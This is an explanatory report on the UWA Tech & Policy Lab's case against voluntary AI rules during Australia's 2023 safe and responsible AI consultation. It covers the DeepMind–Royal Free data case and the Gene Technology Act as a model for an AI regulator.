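# The Minderoo Tech &amp; Policy Lab and Australia's safe and responsible AI consultation

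## The lab, the 2023 consultation and the submission

In mid-2023 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, asking the public how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The department received more than 500 submissions from technology companies, banks, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens. Much of the argument was about whether the company that builds or uses an AI system should check that it is safe, under voluntary guidelines, or whether a public authority with legal powers should do so.

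The Tech & Policy Lab at the University of Western Australia (UWA) firmly supports the public authority. The lab is a research centre in Perth that opened in 2020 as the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, under the legal scholar Julia Powles. In September 2024, after the consultation, the government proposed mandatory duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI.

### The lab

The University of Western Australia (UWA) announced the lab in August 2020 as part of its law school, with $4.8 million from Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. UWA said at the launch that digital technology had evaded the laws and responsibilities that protect people and communities from harm, and that the lab would examine how this had happened and put it right. Cambridge, New York University, the University of California, Los Angeles and Oxford were to run companion programmes. Within this larger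 project, UWA's lab in Perth led the work on "tackling lawlessness", while other strands dealt with workers' power and technology in the public interest.

The UWA Tech & Policy Lab uses "lawlessness" to mean a lack of laws, policies and institutions that govern the technology industry effectively and so protect people, and it holds that no jurisdiction in the world has them. This is a very broad claim if taken literally, since the European Union's data protection regulation had applied since 2018. The claim depends mostly on the word "effectively". On this definition, a statute that nobody enforces leaves an industry as lawless as no statute at all, and much of what the lab has since written about AI follows from that.

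The lab supported work on legal remedies from the start. Of the first three projects it backed at other institutions, Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney led one on new remedies in private law, and Will Bateman at the Australian National University led one on protections in public law. The Australian Academy of Science led the third, on data in professional sport.

Powles co-founded the lab with Jacqueline Alderson, a specialist in biomechanics and applied machine learning, and directed it from 2020 to 2025. She is now executive director of the Institute for Technology, Law & Policy at UCLA, according to her University of Western Australia staff profile.

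The foundation made its gifts in 2020 and 2021. The lab now describes itself as the successor to the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, with no continuing tie to the foundation and with funding from government, industry and university sources. The University of Western Australia's *Tackling worldwide challenges in digital technology* (2021), published in August of that year, still uses the old name. The university's *Funding boost to help develop ethical frameworks for tech innovation* (2023) uses the name UWA Tech & Policy Lab. It is dated 31 August 2023, less than four weeks after the consultation closed. Anything the lab sent to the department in mid-2023 therefore most likely went out under the UWA name, though the exact date of the change is unclear.

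### The rules in force in 2023

The consultation opened on 1 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, said in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' press release *Safe and responsible AI* that Australia already had some safeguards for AI and the government wanted to know whether they were fit for purpose. Australian businesses were slow to adopt AI, and the department also hoped that better rules would increase adoption by raising public trust in the technology, as the law firm Sidley explained in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

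Australia had no statute written for AI, but its general laws applied to AI. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) listed privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination law, along with rules for sectors such as medical devices, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. Respondents to the consultation identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. For example, it was uncertain whether a person who makes a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, could be liable under consumer law for misleading and deceptive conduct.

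The AI Ethics Principles, eight short statements that the government published in November 2019, existed alongside the law. Under five of them, as worded in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), an AI system should benefit individuals, society and the environment; respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy; be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination; uphold privacy and keep data secure; and operate reliably for its intended purpose. Under the other three, people should be able to find out when AI is significantly affecting them or engaging with them (transparency and explainability), challenge what a system does to them through a timely process (contestability), and identify who is responsible for its outcomes (accountability).

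The principles were voluntary, and organisations faced no penalty under them for falling short. Several large companies volunteered to try them, including National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*. In *Australia's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework*, the law firm NGM described the principles as "entirely voluntary" and said that some uses, such as accounting software with AI in it, did not call for a full analysis against all eight.

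The full text of the principles goes further than the headline versions. Under contestability, the department wrote that knowing redress is possible is key to public trust in AI. Under accountability, it wrote that systems with a significant impact on a person's rights should be open to external review. But the principles do not name a body to carry out such a review, or create a right that a person could enforce in a court or tribunal. If a bank's model wrongly rejected a loan application, the applicant could cite the contestability principle but could not make the bank follow it. Any legal claim would have to rely on privacy, consumer or discrimination law.

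Businesses told the government about a different problem: they struggled to navigate the many principles, guidelines and frameworks on responsible AI, and needed someone to turn principles into practical steps. The department did some of that work in October 2025, when it published a simpler *Guidance for AI Adoption*, with six practices that build on the eight principles.

### What the department asked

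The department asked the public twenty questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in full in *Mind the Gap*. Topics included definitions, gaps in existing law, whether to ban some uses of AI outright, and whether public bodies and private companies should face different rules. The department defined "governance" to include voluntary mechanisms as well as regulation, so its framing did not commit it to legislating.

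The last seven of the twenty questions concern what the department called a risk-based approach, in which an organisation's duties increase with the harm its system could do. The department drew on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and sketched three tiers, which Sidley summarised.

| Tier | Impact | Examples | What the organisation would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, chatbots that direct customers to services | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring and documentation |
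| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit scoring for loans, chatbots that direct people to emergency services, generative AI in education and employment | Comprehensive self-assessment, meaningful points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring and documentation |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most onerous duties, including external audits |

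In this draft, only the high tier clearly involves an outside assessor. A lender that scores loan applicants by algorithm falls in the middle tier and assesses itself, even though, according to the draft, the effects on an applicant may be lasting and hard to undo.

In question 20, the department asked whether a risk-based approach should "be a voluntary or self-regulation tool or be mandated through regulation". It also asked whether the approach should apply to public organisations, private ones or both, and to developers (who build AI systems), deployers (who put them to use) or both. In none of the twenty questions did the department mention remedies for people harmed by AI or ask which authority should enforce the rules, although respondents could have raised either under question 2, on gaps in existing regulation.

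### How people answered

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a deadline of 26 July 2023 but accepted responses until 4 August. It received over 500 submissions, more than 20% of them from individuals, and counted 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The law firm now called HSF Kramer (2023), which had also made a submission, reported that 448 submissions were published. The government said it had published every submission that was not confidential, which would explain the difference.

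According to the government, submissions "broadly agreed" that voluntary commitments from companies are insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. They disagreed over the legal form that binding rules should take. Industry groups preferred to strengthen or clarify existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, in some cases a dedicated AI Act. An academic centre calling for enforceable rules in 2023 would therefore have shared the view of many other submissions.

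The sample of submissions that HSF Kramer read shows the range of views more clearly. Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI all supported a risk-based approach. OpenAI encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments while legislation caught up, but also recommended registration and licensing for future foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, doubted that a risk-based approach could deal well with risks that depend on context. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national research centre, asked who would decide which risk tier a system belonged in, since some parties would have an incentive to underestimate the risk. It added that some harms from AI have no legal remedy.

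The lab later made arguments similar to these last points, but they cannot be credited to the lab alone because other academics had put them to the government in 2023.

### The lab's submission

It is not known what, if anything, the lab told the department. Searches under both of the lab's names and under Powles's name found neither a submission nor any page confirming that the lab made one. A submission may be among the 448 that the department published, or among the confidential ones. The government's summary of the responses quotes UNICEF and the industry body Insurtech Australia by name, among others, but not the lab.

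Powles could also have put her views to officials without a submission from the lab. Husic had appointed her to the department's advisory committee on a national robotics strategy, where she served from 2022 to 2024, and over the same years she belonged to a think tank on responsible AI at the government's National AI Centre. Her profile lists these appointments but not what she said there.

The lab's position has to be reconstructed from later documents. The most useful is a short article for general readers, *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, by Powles and Haris Yusoff, dated 14 October 2024. They argued that voluntary principles did not really constrain the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and proposed the country's Gene Technology Regulator as a model. Powles signed as the lab's director and Yusoff as a research associate there, so the article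 is the closest thing available to a statement of the lab's view, although it was signed by two people and not by the lab. It also responds to a September 2024 government paper on mandatory guardrails, so its specific criticisms cannot have appeared in a submission written more than a year earlier.

*Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff's 2025 article in the *University of Western Australia Law Review*, makes the same case at much greater length and with legal detail. It compares Australia's Gene Technology Act with the European AI Act, mainly as they apply to health care. Yusoff thanks Powles as supervisor in the first footnote, but the article is one researcher's work, not an institutional statement. It too relies on material that did not exist in mid-2023, because the European Union did not adopt its Act until June 2024.

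The best evidence of the lab's thinking at the time of the consultation is the research grant of 31 August 2023. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade awarded $494,220 to a team under the lab and the Indian non-profit IT for Change to study how governments in the Indo-Pacific can secure ethical conduct in new technologies. Powles told the University of Western Australia that most work on ethical frameworks looks at how principles guide the behaviour of individuals and organisations. Her team would instead "search behind ethical frameworks to identify the backstop of the State", meaning levers such as funding, procurement, registration and regulation. Her statement describes a research programme and recommends nothing to the department, but it shows that the lab had doubts about ethics principles without state power behind them within weeks of the consultation, and more than a year before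 the gene technology article.

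## Why the lab rejected voluntary, industry-led rules

By October 2024 Powles had developed those doubts about ethics principles into an argument against self-regulation, in which companies set, apply or check the rules for their own conduct. People often use the term loosely for any light-touch scheme, so it helps to ask who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to companies that don't.

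| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Government, an industry body or both | Usually the organisation that signed up | No legal penalty, and the organisation can leave |
| Self-regulation | Companies or their trade body | The same companies or trade body | Whatever the industry imposes on itself |
| Co-regulation | Industry drafts; a public regulator accepts or rejects | The regulator, often from company reports | Legal orders or penalties |
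| Mandatory rules | Parliament or a regulator | A regulator, an outside auditor or sometimes the company itself | Fines, orders or loss of permission |

These arrangements overlap. Officials wrote the AI Ethics Principles, but organisations decide whether to adopt them and judge their own compliance, so the principles work as self-regulation. A binding law can also contain self-regulation if it lets a company decide how risky its own product is, and the lab objects to that as well.

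Australia had already tried some of these arrangements on social media, and the policy group Reset.Tech Australia used the results as evidence in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023). Only eight platforms had signed the voluntary code on misinformation, and Telegram, a known channel for it, had not. Under the Online Safety Act, industry drafted safety codes, and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent them back as too weak. The commissioner accepted six on the second attempt and rejected two for good. Reset.Tech Australia called this a failure of co-regulation. It could equally count as a slow success for the regulator's veto, since the commissioner eventually accepted six revised codes.

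### The lab's argument

The October 2024 article by Powles and Yusoff contains all four premises of the lab's case. The first is that voluntary principles have "no real hold" on the organisations that develop and deploy AI. This is plainly true in law, but the article contains no evidence that it is true of companies' behaviour. It includes no audit of companies that adopted the principles and no comparison with companies that did not. Some of the banks and technology firms that volunteered to try the principles may have changed a product as a result.

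Powles and Yusoff's second premise is that every later piece of national guidance derived from the same eight principles and urged business, government and schools to put them into practice. If those principles do not work, the government spent five years issuing new documents without gaining any new means of enforcement.

Powles and Yusoff also objected that the regulation then under consideration "outsources risk assessment and management to commercial AI providers". They did not explain why a company would judge badly, but Reset.Tech Australia had argued in July 2023 that companies that classify their own technology have a "perverse incentive" to choose a lower risk level. Under the department's 2023 draft tiers, for example, a lender that rated its loan-scoring model as low risk would need only a basic self-assessment, while an honest rating would require frequent monitoring and points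 of human involvement. The incentive is real, but how often companies would act on it depends on their chance of getting caught and on what they would then be liable for under general law.

The last premise is that AI policy usually involves an "impossible compromise" between protecting the public and supporting industry. This objection differs from the others because a statutory regulator with both jobs would face the same conflict. It supports giving a regulator a narrow mandate more than it supports binding rules. It is also in some tension with the article's ending, where Powles and Yusoff argue that regulation saves innovation. If they are right, protecting the public and supporting industry are compatible at least in the long run, and the conflict is mostly about short-term cost and delay.

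### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospitals

The lab's article describes few cases, but Powles had studied one in detail before the lab existed. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) examined a deal between DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, and the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs public hospitals. Hal Hodson, a critic of the deal, was the journalist who had first reported its scale, so the study partly covers his own story.

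From late 2015 the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. DeepMind used them to develop Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The trust neither told the patients nor asked for their consent.

DeepMind assured the public that it was working only on kidney injury, that it was not applying AI to the records for the moment, and that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson compared these assurances with the eight-page agreement that Google and the trust had signed in September 2015. The agreement allowed Google to build tools for diagnosis and decision support across a range of conditions and organs. It did not limit the use of AI or require Google to keep the records apart from other data it held. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt that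 DeepMind was sincere, but they objected that its promises had little or no legal foundation.

The checks before the transfer were weak too. DeepMind completed a standard NHS self-assessment of its computer security, which did not cover what data was moving or why. The privacy impact assessment, also a self-assessment, began nine days after the parties signed. It left out the historical records and the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. The trust and DeepMind relied on "direct care", the rule that lets a clinical team share a patient's records on the basis of implied consent. But by the trust's figure, kidney injury affected about one in six inpatients, and Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind could not be caring directly for everyone else in the dataset.

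Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). According to *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) by Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that later represented patients against Google, the trust had no valid legal basis for the processing and told patients too little about it. It also sent more records than the test needed, and its contract did too little to limit what DeepMind could process. The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000 but instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practice.

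The ruling was therefore against a public hospital trust, not the company. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint "data controller", an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data and carries the main legal duties. The commissioner instead treated DeepMind as a processor acting on the trust's instructions. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* went further and called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", since most of the failings would have arisen if the trust had built the app alone. DeepMind still accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted the company had not seen its work as accountable to patients and the public ("We got that wrong"). They also said the first agreement, which a fuller contract replaced in 2016, should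 have been more detailed.

DeepMind's own oversight panel offers better evidence for the lab. In 2016 the company invited nine prominent people to review its health work. Powles and Hodson doubted that hand-picked reviewers would ever seriously oppose the company. They were too pessimistic, since in 2018 the panel warned that DeepMind might use its access to data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Google's parent. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and in September 2019 it confirmed that the transfer was complete. The panel was to end with the move. According to a Financial Times report republished as BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a spokesperson explained that a structure designed for a British entity was unlikely to suit a global one. Whatever the reason, DeepMind could still dissolve a panel that had publicly criticised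 it.

Powles told the same newspaper that the move proved DeepMind's promise about Google "meaningless without a contractual back-up". This is only partly right, because the move showed how easily a reorganisation could make an assurance obsolete, but not that anyone had linked patients' records to Google accounts. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, said that the data stayed under the hospitals' strict control, and the trust told Digital Health (*Royal Free*, 2018) that "nothing will change without our consent".

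Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, but the High Court struck out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). This form of group action required every member to have a realistic claim, including anyone whose record held only trivial information that they had already made public. The judges noted that individual patients might have had valid claims. They did not decide how many people's data DeepMind had used in testing, which Google put at 200 to 300 and Prismall at 1.6 million.

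The case is good evidence that a company and its customer can assess themselves and miss the main problem. It is weaker evidence against voluntary principles, because binding data protection law already applied and the trust broke it. No regulator commented publicly for more than a year after the deal, and the eventual ruling carried no fine, which is close to what the lab means by "lawlessness". It is also a single case that people studied because it had gone wrong. By Powles and Hodson's own account, DeepMind's research projects with two other London hospital trusts avoided many of these problems, because the company received anonymised data and obtained research approval before it began work.

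### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of voluntary measures in the 2023 consultation could support them as a temporary step. OpenAI argued for commitments ahead of legislation, and it and other AI companies had just made such commitments to the White House. In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI said it would also invest in research that could inform regulation, such as ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

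The argument for voluntary rules is strong, because a company can act on a promise the day it signs, and its experience can help officials write rules that work. In 2023 the alternative was often no rule at all, so showing that promises are weaker than law does not answer this argument. The lab has no known direct reply, but its complaint about repetition suggests one. Australia's principles dated from 2019 and were still voluntary five years later. The White House commitments had a condition for ending but no end date, so they too could last as long as legislators delayed.

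CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed seven non-regulatory initiatives, including industry best practices, measures of trustworthiness and a national "sandbox" where organisations could experiment with responsible AI methods. Earlier work by the agency's researchers makes the thinking behind such tools clearer. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that ethics principles without further guidance leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". They collected practices for governing and engineering whole AI systems because existing work concentrated on algorithms and on principles that can be treated mathematically, such as fairness.

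CSIRO's researchers and the lab therefore agree that principles alone achieve little, but they disagree about what else is needed. A catalogue of good practice can teach engineers who want to build a fair system but do not know how, which a fine cannot do. It will not persuade a company that knows how but finds it too expensive. Both situations surely occur, and CSIRO's tools would also be useful under mandatory rules.

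Powles and Yusoff argued that government should build a national evidence base with scientists, social researchers and civil society, in answer to the related argument that companies understand their systems better than any official can. Powles and Hodson had earlier blamed part of this knowledge gap on secrecy, because Google could rely on commercial confidentiality and had few duties to explain itself. Disclosure rules would narrow the gap, though a regulator would still need staff who could understand what companies disclosed.

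Powles and Hodson responded to the argument that the faster DeepMind moved, the more lives it could save. They conceded that this might be true, but warned that a hurried tool could give harmful advice in unusual cases, and that a scandal could lose later projects the public's trust. Suleyman and King did report a benefit from Streams, which nurses said saved them up to two hours a day.

Industry also worried that rules would be too broad. According to HSF Kramer, National Australia Bank wanted new AI regulation only where existing law left a gap, so that it would not duplicate other duties or hinder innovation. Many uses of AI are routine. Insurtech Australia's *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023) described members using it for fraud detection, pricing and claims. Powles and Yusoff replied that a regulator can oversee a whole technology and still exempt low-risk work, as Australia's gene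 technology regulator does. They said this record showed that regulation saves innovation, a claim Powles had also made about health data in 2017. Reset.Tech Australia added that drafting industry codes is itself a burden, and that small firms end up relying on large international platforms to lead the work.

### Other critics in 2023

The lab was one of several groups that rejected purely voluntary rules. Reset.Tech Australia wanted the government to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models, and cited a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults in which only 21% trusted social media companies to write their own codes. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, said regulation must make responsible AI mandatory. The Human Technology Institute (2023), at the University of Technology Sydney, recommended an AI commissioner and an Australian AI Act. ADM+S's *Submission in response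 to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), from the national research centre on automated decisions, warned that existing regulators were already short of resources and asked for more ways for unions and advocacy groups to enforce the rules.

The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, was more cautious about the form of the law. It wanted a precautionary approach wherever existing law proved insufficient. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* called for broadening existing statutes and, where necessary, adding new targeted ones, "not just a soft law approach of a voluntary code". But the Law Council opposed a comprehensive AI Act. A body could thus accept most of the lab's criticism of voluntary rules and still prefer to spread the work across existing laws and regulators, whereas the lab would later propose a single specialist regulator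 for AI.

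## What enforceable, rights-based accountability would require

Powles and Yusoff described the regulation they wanted partly by saying that the government's September 2024 proposals had "no oversight, no consequences, no refusal, no redress". They did not define these terms, though three of the four are fairly clear from ordinary use.

Oversight means that someone outside the company can examine a system and its records, such as an official who can test a bank's loan-scoring model without the bank's permission. Review by the bank's own risk committee is not oversight in this sense. Consequences are penalties for breaking a rule, such as a fine or the loss of permission to use the model. Redress is a remedy for the person harmed, such as reversing the decision for an applicant who was wrongly rejected. A fine paid to the government gives the applicant nothing, so the law has to provide for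 redress separately.

The power to refuse could belong to a regulator, who might deny permission for a loan model, or to an applicant, who might refuse to be scored by it and ask for a human decision. Powles and Yusoff admired a regulator with the power to say no, but they also complained that the public has no meaningful chance to assent to uses of AI. A law could grant one power without the other, since a regulator could approve a loan model that no applicant can avoid.

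### Rights and risks

A risk-based law regulates a system according to how much harm it could do overall, whereas a rights-based law protects what each person is owed. Suppose a loan model predicts defaults well overall but rejects women more often than men with the same finances. An assessor might judge the total harm small enough to accept. Under a rights-based law, a rejected woman has a claim she can bring herself, however well the model works for everyone else. Most laws mix the two approaches, and a risk assessment can help a company avoid violating rights.

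Australia had no federal human rights Act in 2023. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Response to Safe and Responsible AI In Australia Discussion Paper* told the department that the Constitution "explicitly lacks human rights". This is slightly overstated, since the Constitution protects religious freedom and a few other rights. Federal statutes also prohibit discrimination by race, sex, disability and age. A person can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission and, if that fails, go to court. In *The Need for Human Rights-centred AI* (2023), the commission warned of severe consequences for human rights if AI lacked safeguards and human oversight.

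The woman in the example could therefore sue under existing law if she found out how the model treated other applicants. A man whom the same model rejected because of a data error would have a weaker case. He could use the Privacy Act to ask the lender to correct its records, but he would have no general right to an explanation or to a new decision by a person.

### Two submissions on digital rights

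Two advocacy groups told the department in 2023 how they would fill these gaps. Digital Rights Watch, a charity founded in 2016, and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a membership organisation founded in 1994, both wanted human rights that people could enforce under federal law, a stronger Privacy Act and a category of banned uses. Both considered the AI Ethics Principles ineffective. Floreani (2023) wrote "We don't trust AI companies to self-regulate" in *Submission*, summing up Digital Rights Watch's view of voluntary codes.

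Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia disagreed about whether Australia needed a law specifically for AI. Digital Rights Watch wanted one modelled on the EU's AI Act, along with reforms to existing statutes. Electronic Frontiers Australia thought there was probably no need, and wanted regulators to have the money and powers to enforce existing law first. Its best example was Robodebt, a government scheme that used automation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The scheme involved no AI, so an AI statute would not have covered it. But better enforcement can't give people a right that no statute contains. Digital Rights Watch's answer was more complete because it asked for rights to opt out of automated decisions, to appeal against them and to receive a plain-language explanation.

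Electronic Frontiers Australia said more about remedies. It argued that individuals and groups should be able to sue, because regulators can fail to act and can't pursue every violation. It also wanted the government to compensate people harmed by its automated systems, and to pay exemplary damages (a punitive sum on top of compensation) to give officials a reason to take care. Digital Rights Watch suggested a private right to sue over misuse of biometric data such as face scans, modelled on a 2008 Illinois law.

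The groups also differed on risk. Digital Rights Watch accepted a risk-based approach but found the department's three tiers crude. It said the tiers mixed the technology with its uses, whereas road law has separate rules for building cars and driving them. It also said they ignored the cumulative effect of many "low-risk" systems. Electronic Frontiers Australia called the approach "fundamentally flawed" for new technology, because without a history of incidents an assessor can only guess. It suggested small trials under tight controls, with both good and bad results published.

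### How Australia regulates gene technology

Powles and Yusoff's model for AI regulation is the Gene Technology Act 2000, which already regulates genetically modified organisms in much this way. The Act took effect in June 2001, and its only object is to protect people's health and safety and the environment from risks of gene technology.

The Act applies to the process of modifying genes by any technique, so it covers the work from the first laboratory experiment, whether or not the organism looks dangerous. It covers "dealings" that include making, breeding, supplying and possessing the organism. According to Yusoff, the drafters kept the definitions broad so that they would not go out of date.

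Every dealing is illegal unless it falls into a permitted category. Basic laboratory methods are exempt from licensing if they meet set conditions. Work that is "notifiable low risk" can go ahead in approved facilities. The *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* list the work that qualifies. In an emergency such as a disease outbreak, a minister can quickly authorise a dealing. Most other work needs a licence, either for contained work or for intentional release into the environment.

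The University of Queensland, for example, needed a release licence for a field trial of sorghum with altered reproduction, and received one in March 2025. An application like this goes through several steps:

1. The university applies and supplies information about the organism and the proposed trial.
2. The regulator's staff draft a risk assessment and risk management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages long. They identify how the organism could cause harm and how to prevent it. They do not weigh economic or other benefits at any stage.
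3. A technical committee of scientists, with at least one lay member, reviews the draft. For a commercial release the regulator must consult it twice, once before drafting the plan and once on the plan itself.
4. The public can comment on the draft.
5. The regulator grants a licence only if satisfied that the risks can be managed, attaches conditions and publishes the reasons.
6. Inspectors monitor the work, and the university's own biosafety committee helps to manage the risks on site.

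A second committee advises on ethics and community concerns. Powles and Yusoff presented it as one of two expert bodies integrated into the regulator's decisions, but its role is much smaller. The regulator has no duty to ask for its advice on licences, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The committee met once in 2024–25, while the technical committee met seven times.

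The scheme is also less independent of politics than the lab's article implies. A minister appointed new members to both committees in December 2025 (OGTR 2026), and the health department supplies the regulator's staff. But the regulator holds an independent statutory office, and the ministers who oversee the scheme take no direct part in individual risk assessments.

### Caseload and penalties

At 30 June 2025 there were 66 current licences for release, 172 for contained work and 3,077 active low-risk dealings. OGTR had issued 44 licences over the previous year, including 12 for release, 11 of which were for limited trials. Its inspectors visited 128 certified facilities and 13 field trial sites, or 42% of the trial sites operating at the start of the year. OGTR also assessed 98 reports of possible breaches. It described almost 100 incidents as self-reported, so most of the information about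 possible breaches came from the organisations themselves.

The regulator very rarely refuses an application. In 2024–25 it approved 941 applications of all kinds, many of them for routine changes to facilities, and refused one. Applicants withdrew another 28. The power to refuse may still be useful, because applicants who know the regulator can reject them have good reason to prepare safe proposals. But in practice the conditions attached to approvals matter far more than refusals, and a similar AI regulator would probably approve nearly every application.

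The Act provides for serious penalties. The version on the Federal Register of Legislation (2016) makes it an offence to deal with a modified organism without a licence or to breach a licence's conditions. Each offence also has a strict-liability version, for which a prosecutor need not prove intent. Amendments on the Federal Register of Legislation (2007) set a maximum of five years in prison or 2,000 penalty units for an aggravated, knowing breach of emergency conditions. At the $330 unit rate set in November 2024, that fine would be $660,000.

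The regulator seldom needs such penalties. It has never had to prosecute an institution's biosafety committee, according to Yusoff, and every suspension of a facility's certification in 2024–25 came at the holder's request. That could reflect good compliance, light enforcement or both. Most licence holders are universities, research institutes and companies that depend on the regulator for future approvals, so they have strong reasons to cooperate. A foreign software company with a few Australian customers might have much less reason to do so.

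### Yusoff's comparison with the EU AI Act

The Gene Technology Act and the EU's AI Act differ mainly in four respects.

| | Gene Technology Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect health, safety and the environment | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights; also support innovation and the uptake of AI |
| Trigger | Use of gene technology, from early research onwards | Mainly a finished system's entry to the market |
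| Who assesses risk | The regulator for licences; an in-house committee for low-risk work | Usually the provider; an outside body for some high-risk products |
| Public participation | Comment on draft plans for releases, plus regular reviews of the scheme | Consultation while the law was drafted, but little role in assessing individual systems |

Yusoff argued that the EU's second objective lets market considerations override protection. That danger is real, but the gene technology scheme has its own weakness. Its regulator ignores benefits, so it cannot take into account the patients who go without a useful treatment while it reviews an application. The same omission could be serious for a diagnostic AI tool in a region with few doctors.

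The process trigger is harder to apply to AI. Gene technology has a recognisable starting point, when someone modifies genetic material, and most of the work happens in known facilities. The AI equivalent might be when someone trains a model, adapts it for a hospital or puts it to a new use. Yusoff does not choose among these, and accepts that Australia might use a product trigger instead and add specialist committees in hospitals.

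Yusoff overstates the contrast in who assesses risk. He says the regulator must approve all dealings, as he and Powles also claimed in their article. But under the low-risk stream, an institution's own biosafety committee assesses the work. According to OGTR, the institution can then wait until the 30 September after that financial year ends to report it. This resembles the in-house assessment that the lab objects to in AI.

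The safeguards still include certified or otherwise approved facilities and at least one outside member on the institution's committee. The most important safeguard is that a new kind of gene technology needs a licence until the regulations list it as exempt or low risk, whereas most of the EU Act does not apply to a new kind of AI system until lawmakers list it as high risk. Mistakes in an Australian-style list would therefore usually lead to too much scrutiny, rather than too little as with the EU's list.

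Yusoff also wrote that the EU Act gives people harmed by AI no recourse. The 2021 and 2022 papers he cited discussed the Act before its adoption. The final version lets people complain to a national authority and, for certain high-risk decisions, request an explanation. It still creates no right to compensation, so the criticism is partly right.

### A hospital note-taking tool

One of Yusoff's examples is a tool that writes notes for clinicians. Suppose a hospital buys software that listens to consultations and puts a summary into each patient's record. A patient mentions an allergy to penicillin, but the software records no allergies. Another doctor relies on the record and prescribes penicillin.

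Under the EU Act, the provider first classifies the tool by its intended purpose. If the provider describes it as administrative software, it may count as minimal risk and need no external assessment. If it counts as a medical device, as some scholars argue it should, it could be high risk, although the danger to the patient is the same under either classification. The provider of a high-risk tool would have to manage foreseeable errors, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after sale, and an outside body would probably check its compliance. The company behind the underlying language model has separate duties, mostly to keep technical documents and publish certain information.

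Under a law modelled on the Gene Technology Act, nobody could use the tool until it fell into a permitted category. If it were new, the regulator might license a trial in a few wards and require clinicians to check every note against a recording. A hospital committee would review errors and report them. If the results were good, the regulator could later list such tools as low risk under the same conditions.

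This process would have a better chance of catching the false allergy record before the tool spread to other hospitals, but only if the regulator saw the danger. An official who put all note-taking software in the exempt stream at the outset would make the same mistake as the EU provider. A licence also would not compensate the patient, who would still have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

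### Too many uses to license?

Powles and Yusoff pointed to the exempt and low-risk streams to answer the objection that AI is already "out of the bag" and has too many mundane uses to regulate. They noted that molecular biology is widespread too.

The reply rebuts the claim that every use would need a licence, because a regulator could exempt spam filters and spelling checkers from the first day. But the gene technology scheme covers a much smaller field than AI. It received about 15,000 low-risk notifications in its first 24 years. The government has estimated that about 650 AI companies are headquartered in Australia. If each needed one licence a year, an AI regulator would have to issue about fifteen times as many as the gene technology regulator did in 2024–25. That excludes foreign developers and the far larger number of hospitals, banks and schools that use AI products.

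Sorting by risk is also harder for AI. A laboratory method carries roughly the same risk in any certified facility, but the same language model can draft a lunch menu or summarise a patient's medication. The exempt stream would have to list uses as well as tools, and users would often switch between uses without telling anyone. Yusoff recognised the problem of scale and suggested working sector by sector, with internal AI safety committees in places such as hospitals. This is much more practical than a general licensing scheme, but it would give up some of the central oversight that made the gene technology model attractive.

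The gene technology regulator plans to charge applicants 50% of the actual cost of assessing a commercial licence and 25% for trials (OGTR, 2026). An AI regulator could do the same, but the fees and the wait for an assessment might be harder on a small company than on a large one.

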